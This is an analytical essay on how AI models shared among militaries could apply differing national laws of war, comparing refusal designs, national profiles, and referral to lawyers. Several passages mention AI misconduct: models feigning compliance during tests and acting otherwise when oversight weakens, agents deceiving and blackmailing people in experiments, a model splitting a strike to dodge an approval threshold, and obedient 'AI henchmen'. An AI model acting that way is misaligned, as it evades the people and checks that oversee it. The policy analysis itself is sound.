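NATO allies already share software that helps choose targets. On 25 March 2025 the alliance completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir, for the command that runs its operations. According to a statement by NATO's technology agency, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), the platform uses large language models and other kinds of AI, and supports targeting and planning. A NATO representative told the defence publisher Janes that Maven was already active in nine member countries. In remarks published by AFCEA, a military communications association, Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, described the goal as "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". Poland has also signed its own contract for the software, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks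 Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

Poland may now lay anti-personnel mines, but Britain may not. NATO usually handles such differences by expecting each state to act lawfully within its own legal framework "rather than requiring adherence to a single common body of law", according to a description quoted by Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, in *AI’s Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. This works for people because a British officer arrives with British training and can call a British lawyer. A model that serves both the British and Polish armies needs another source for the law it applies.

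### Eight requests from five governments

The table shows what each government says its own forces may do, as of December 2026. "Unknown" means the government has no clear public position on that request. A "yes" means only that no general ban applies, and each attack must still satisfy the ordinary rules.

| Request | United States | United Kingdom | Lithuania | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
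| Attack civilians as such | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bomb trucks carrying an armed group's oil to buyers | Yes, if analysts can trace the money to military operations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attack an armed group's cook at home | Yes, as a member | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Carry out a strike expected to kill 12 civilians | Depends on the target | Depends on the target | Depends on the target | Depends on the target | Depends on the target |
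| Lay anti-personnel mines | Yes, within the interim policy | No | Yes, since December 2025 | Yes, with precautions | Yes, with precautions |
| Use cluster munitions | Yes | No | Yes, since March 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Sink a suspected drug boat with its crew | Yes, on its government's account | No, according to press reports | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Destroy civilian property as a reprisal | Only in extreme cases | Only in extreme cases, with approval from the top | No | Unknown | No |

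Eleven of the 40 cells are unknown, mostly those about the oil trucks and the cook. Past practice gives some evidence, but Israel's strikes on Hezbollah's bank don't show what its lawyers would say about a truck carrying crude oil. A supplier that wanted to train all five positions into a model would have to ask the governments, and some might decline to answer.

### The strictest rule for everyone

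A supplier could collect every customer's prohibitions and train the model to refuse anything that at least one customer forbids. With these five customers, the model would refuse to help with mines, cluster munitions, reprisals, strikes on drug boats and attacks on civilians. The United States would lose help with four kinds of operation that its government considers lawful in at least some circumstances. Lithuania would lose help with mines and cluster munitions, although it left treaties so that it could have them again.

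The supplier trains the model, but the customer with the strictest law effectively sets its limits for every customer. If the supplier had sold first to Lithuania alone and then to Britain, Lithuania would have lost the model's help with minefields because of a contract it had no part in.

The design also doesn't settle cases on which governments have taken no clear position. None of the five has clearly ruled out attacking the oil trucks or the cook, although other states would object to both, so the supplier would have to decide whether silence counts as a ban. For the strike expected to kill 12 civilians, the supplier has no strictest rule to copy. It could invent a limit, but zero would block many lawful strikes in cities and any higher number would be arbitrary.

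Defenders of this model can reply that it is simple to check and does not depend on anyone entering the right settings. Plans it helps to write should also avoid any method that one of the allies has banned. This is useful to a joint headquarters whose members must all carry out the same plan, but much less useful to Lithuanian staff planning to defend their own border with their own troops. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic would also give the Pentagon an argument for excluding such a model.

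### Only the rules that every state accepts

The opposite approach is to train the model to refuse only what all its customers forbid. In the table, only attacks on civilians as such fit that description. A fuller list would include killing prisoners and attacking the shipwrecked. A supplier could draw much of that list from the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined.

These refusals cost an army almost nothing that it claims a right to do, apart from the rare reprisal that Britain's reservation might allow.

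Suppliers have already done part of this work, since their models refuse most direct requests for obvious war crimes. Given the results of Drinkall's simulated crises, suppliers would also have to train and test the models on long planning tasks.

The main weakness is that the most permissive customer sets the limit. If a British officer asked where to lay anti-personnel mines, the model would help without reminding the officer of the Ottawa Convention. Defenders would say that reminding officers is the army's job, since it trains them and employs lawyers to advise them. They could also point out that a short list is easier to test and seldom needs updating.

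Someone must still write the list of principles that a shared model follows. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a company has no democratic authority to choose those principles, however carefully it reasons. The paper describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model. The resulting principles overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. The experiment shows that public consultation can produce different principles from the company's, but the sample included nobody from the other four countries in the table. For the law of armed conflict, governments have already negotiated common rules in treaties, and a supplier that copied the Geneva Conventions would have a better claim to legitimacy than one that wrote its own rules.

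### Settings for each state

Under this design, the supplier chooses a short list of absolute limits and trains the model to keep them whatever a profile says. Each defence ministry then writes a profile containing its treaties, the dates when they bind it, its military manual and its casualty thresholds. The model reads the profile of whoever sends the request, so it would help a Lithuanian officer plan an anti-personnel minefield but decline the same request from a British officer in the same office.

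This comes closest to NATO's practice, and it handles mines and cluster munitions well. It also resembles a wider proposal by O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who say in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. They argue that agents able to do computer-based work as well as human experts could do serious harm if they are willing to break the law. The agent they propose would refuse an illegal instruction even when obeying would benefit its user.

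Supporters of law-following AI argue that law is a better guide for a machine than morality. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives three reasons: law comes from a small set of authoritative sources, it is usually more precise than moral principles, and it has established ways to resolve disagreements. These reasons are persuasive for American tax law, for example, but less so for attacks in war, because treaties bind some states and not others, "excessive" is imprecise, and no court can settle most disputes between governments. The United States and its allies have disagreed about oil trucks for years, and no one has been able to give a binding answer.

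*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay on the idea, gives a partial reply by defining law-following as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules", so a developer need not teach a model every law in the world. A national profile could be such a set. But the definition doesn't specify who chooses the rules. If the Pentagon writes the American profile, a model that follows it perfectly will presumably help with strikes on the drug boats.

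Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises the problem of conflicting legal regimes and a second problem, that a model may follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Suppose a profile requires a general's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 20 civilians. A model could avoid the requirement by splitting a strike expected to kill 24 into two expected to kill 12 each. To see why this is wrong, the model would need to understand the threshold's purpose, and Hernandez Delgado argues that such understanding brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. The objection is strong, though people apply the purpose of rules every day without agreeing on a whole moral theory.

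Even a perfect profile would not guarantee lawful behaviour. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a model learns to look lawful during tests but behaves differently when oversight weakens. The evidence includes experiments at Anthropic in which AI agents deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit prohibitions. Those experiments did not involve military planning, but they are a good reason to keep monitoring a model after an army approves it.

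The law may also be poorly suited to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that conduct that is harmless when people do it may be harmful at a machine's speed and scale. For instance, the proportionality rule applies to each attack, so it does not limit how many attacks an army carries out in a day. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, says the laws of war are difficult for a machine to follow because the rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. A profile can supply the text of a rule but can't do this reasoning.

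Practical failures are more likely in joint work. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* asked in 2022 how coalitions would manage when one country's AI passes its output to another country's analysts. If a model ranks oil trucks under the American profile and a colleague forwards the list to a German analyst, the German profile is never applied. Each list would need a label naming the profile used to produce it, much as intelligence reports carry markings that limit their use. An officer could also borrow a colleague's account to get a different answer, although this would leave a record.

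### No trained refusals, with the state's lawyers deciding

Some governments would rather have a model that answers everything and leave the limits to their own lawyers and commanders. The "all lawful uses" clause suggests this preference, and companies already make separate versions of their models for government work. Abiri quotes Anthropic's statement to TIME magazine that models it supplies to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution" as its public models.

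Abiri concludes from this that the constitution does not govern the military models at all. That goes further than Anthropic's wording, which is consistent with a military version that shares much of the public model's training. But outsiders cannot tell which refusals the military version keeps. Press accounts that Abiri cites describe Claude as part of the Maven platform that US forces use. NATO's announcement of its own version of Maven does not name the language models in it, so an allied officer may not know whether the two versions share a model or refuse the same requests.

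Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer the most detailed plan for putting the state in charge. They want the state to control six things:

- which outputs may inform which operations
- which model receives each task
- when to update or replace a model
- what the system refuses and when it escalates a request
- the records
- final approval of any action

The supplier's model produces analysis. Software that the state owns then checks the analysis against national rules and sends it to a person, who must approve any action. If a supplier withdraws its model or changes what the model refuses to do, the state replaces it with another. Allies could use different models as long as they share a format for rules, records and approvals.

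Wei and Shu are promoting their own framework, keep its internal methods secret and report no experiment. Their plan also has a gap, because software around a model can block an answer but cannot supply one that the model has refused to give. If Claude declined to plan a Lithuanian minefield, the Lithuanian army's software could only send the request to a different model. A state that wants to control refusals therefore needs either a model that never refuses or a second model good enough to take over when the first one does.

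Critics of this design worry about what a government could do with a model that never refuses. A Lawfare article uses "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to the people they serve and have no built-in commitment to the law. It discusses a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival. Soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and might also fear punishment, but an AI agent has no such fear. As an army gives more work to software, fewer people are in a position to refuse such an order.

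Defenders can answer that people still give and carry out the orders, at least while the model only advises. They can also repeat the Pentagon's argument that elected officials should set the limits. Abiri agrees that such questions belong to legislatures and treaties, but leaving them to a defence ministry's lawyers is different. The argument is weakest where nobody outside the government can check those lawyers' advice, as with the secret opinion on the drug boats.

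### National models

Governments that distrust a foreign supplier can also build or buy at home. France is testing Arcadia, a command system that it presents as an alternative to Maven. French defence suppliers, including the AI company Mistral, provide its technology, according to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. France plans to have an operational version by mid-2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, Germany has drawn up a shortlist without Palantir, and the Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European replacement within two years.

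A model built for one army could follow that army's law without compromise. France could have Mistral train in the Ottawa Convention and leave out every American interpretation of the law. But France has begun to offer Arcadia to its allies, and if they buy it, they will be sharing the French model. German officials see a similar problem, warning in internal notes seen by Politico that adopting Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one.

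A home-grown system may also be less capable. A person familiar with Germany's plans told Reuters that the options on Germany's shortlist would not match Palantir's software but should provide about 80% of what the country needs within a year. Smaller armies have less choice because few could pay for their own model.

European governments worry mainly that a supplier or its government might cut them off. Palantir has promised that NATO's system has no "kill switch", according to Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026). Even if it has none, a company could still change what the next version of a model refuses.

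### A model that flags the problem and refers it to a person

The last design changes how the model responds when a request raises a legal problem. The model identifies the rule that may apply, lists the facts or interpretations the answer depends on, and sends the request to a legal adviser from the user's own country, rather than refusing or silently complying. The adviser and the commander make the decision. In a stricter version, the model also withholds the disputed part of its answer until the adviser responds.

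This suits requests on which governments are silent or the law requires judgement. If asked to rank the oil trucks, the model could list those carrying diesel to armoured vehicles as military objectives and put the crude tankers in a separate group, noting that the United States and most other states disagree on how to treat them. For the strike expected to kill 12 civilians, it could give the estimate and leave the judgement to the commander. A British adviser would stop the request for a minefield, while a Lithuanian adviser would probably let it through.

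The model first has to detect the problem, and even the most compliant model in the WARBENCH test missed some legal constraints. Newer models probably do better, but any miss is dangerous if staff come to treat the lack of a flag as legal approval.

Too many flags would also cause trouble. Suppose a headquarters handles 1,000 proposed targets a day, about the rate reported for the war with Iran, and the model flags a tenth of them. If a legal adviser needs 15 minutes to review each flag, the reviews would take 25 hours of work a day. Four lawyers could manage that, but they would be under pressure to approve quickly. If the model flagged half the targets, the headquarters would need about 16 lawyers. An autonomous weapon in the middle of an attack could not wait for a lawyer to review a flag.

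Defenders would say that a headquarters without enough lawyers to examine its doubtful targets is attacking too fast. Hill makes a related point about NATO, where allies might see AI that speeds up decisions as a way to avoid political control by the alliance's governing council. Wei and Shu also think that having a human "in the loop" is too weak a safeguard on its own. They would let staff reject an output without disrupting their work and see which model, data and rules produced it, and they would send serious cases to a higher level automatically. A flag that an officer can dismiss with one click would not meet that standard.

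Referral also cannot make the adviser independent. An American military lawyer who received a flag about a drug boat would have to follow the attorney general's opinion that the strikes are lawful. The flag probably wouldn't stop the strike, but it would leave a record of the question that might matter to a later investigation. A British analyst's flag about the same boat could stop Britain from passing its information to the Americans.

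### Writing the design into the contract

An army that wants one of these designs has to ask for it before it buys. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a state can use procurement to turn legal duties into requirements that a supplier must meet and prove it has met. They want governments to write testable requirements before inviting bids and to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and documentation. They acknowledge that officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge a supplier's claims.

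Current practice is uneven. A 2022 US strategy called for "standard AI contract language" covering independent testing, monitoring, and what happens if the military cannot use a product in line with its ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how such guidance works when the Pentagon is trying to buy much faster. In November 2025, Britain began a pilot that tests AI models for performance, reliability, robustness and security, a list that does not mention legality. In Ukraine, military units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace. The products must reportedly pass a review against Ukrainian law, the law of armed conflict and NATO-compatible standards, but few details of the review are public.

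NATO took six months to go from stating its requirements to acquiring Maven. A purchase that fast leaves little time to compare 32 countries' legal positions, but the contract could postpone much of that work by specifying who will do it. For a model with national settings, the contract could state who writes each country's profile, who may edit it and what the model does when a request involves two countries. For a model that flags problems, the buyer could require it to flag at least 95% of the test cases that the buyer's lawyers consider unlawful and no more than 5% of those they consider lawful.

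Contracts for a shared model need one more term, because a change that one customer negotiates may reach all the others in the next version. The supplier could promise to tell every customer what has changed and to keep the old version available while their lawyers review the change. A government might object that this notice would reveal its classified plans to its allies. The notice could omit which country asked for the change, although with only a few customers the others might guess.
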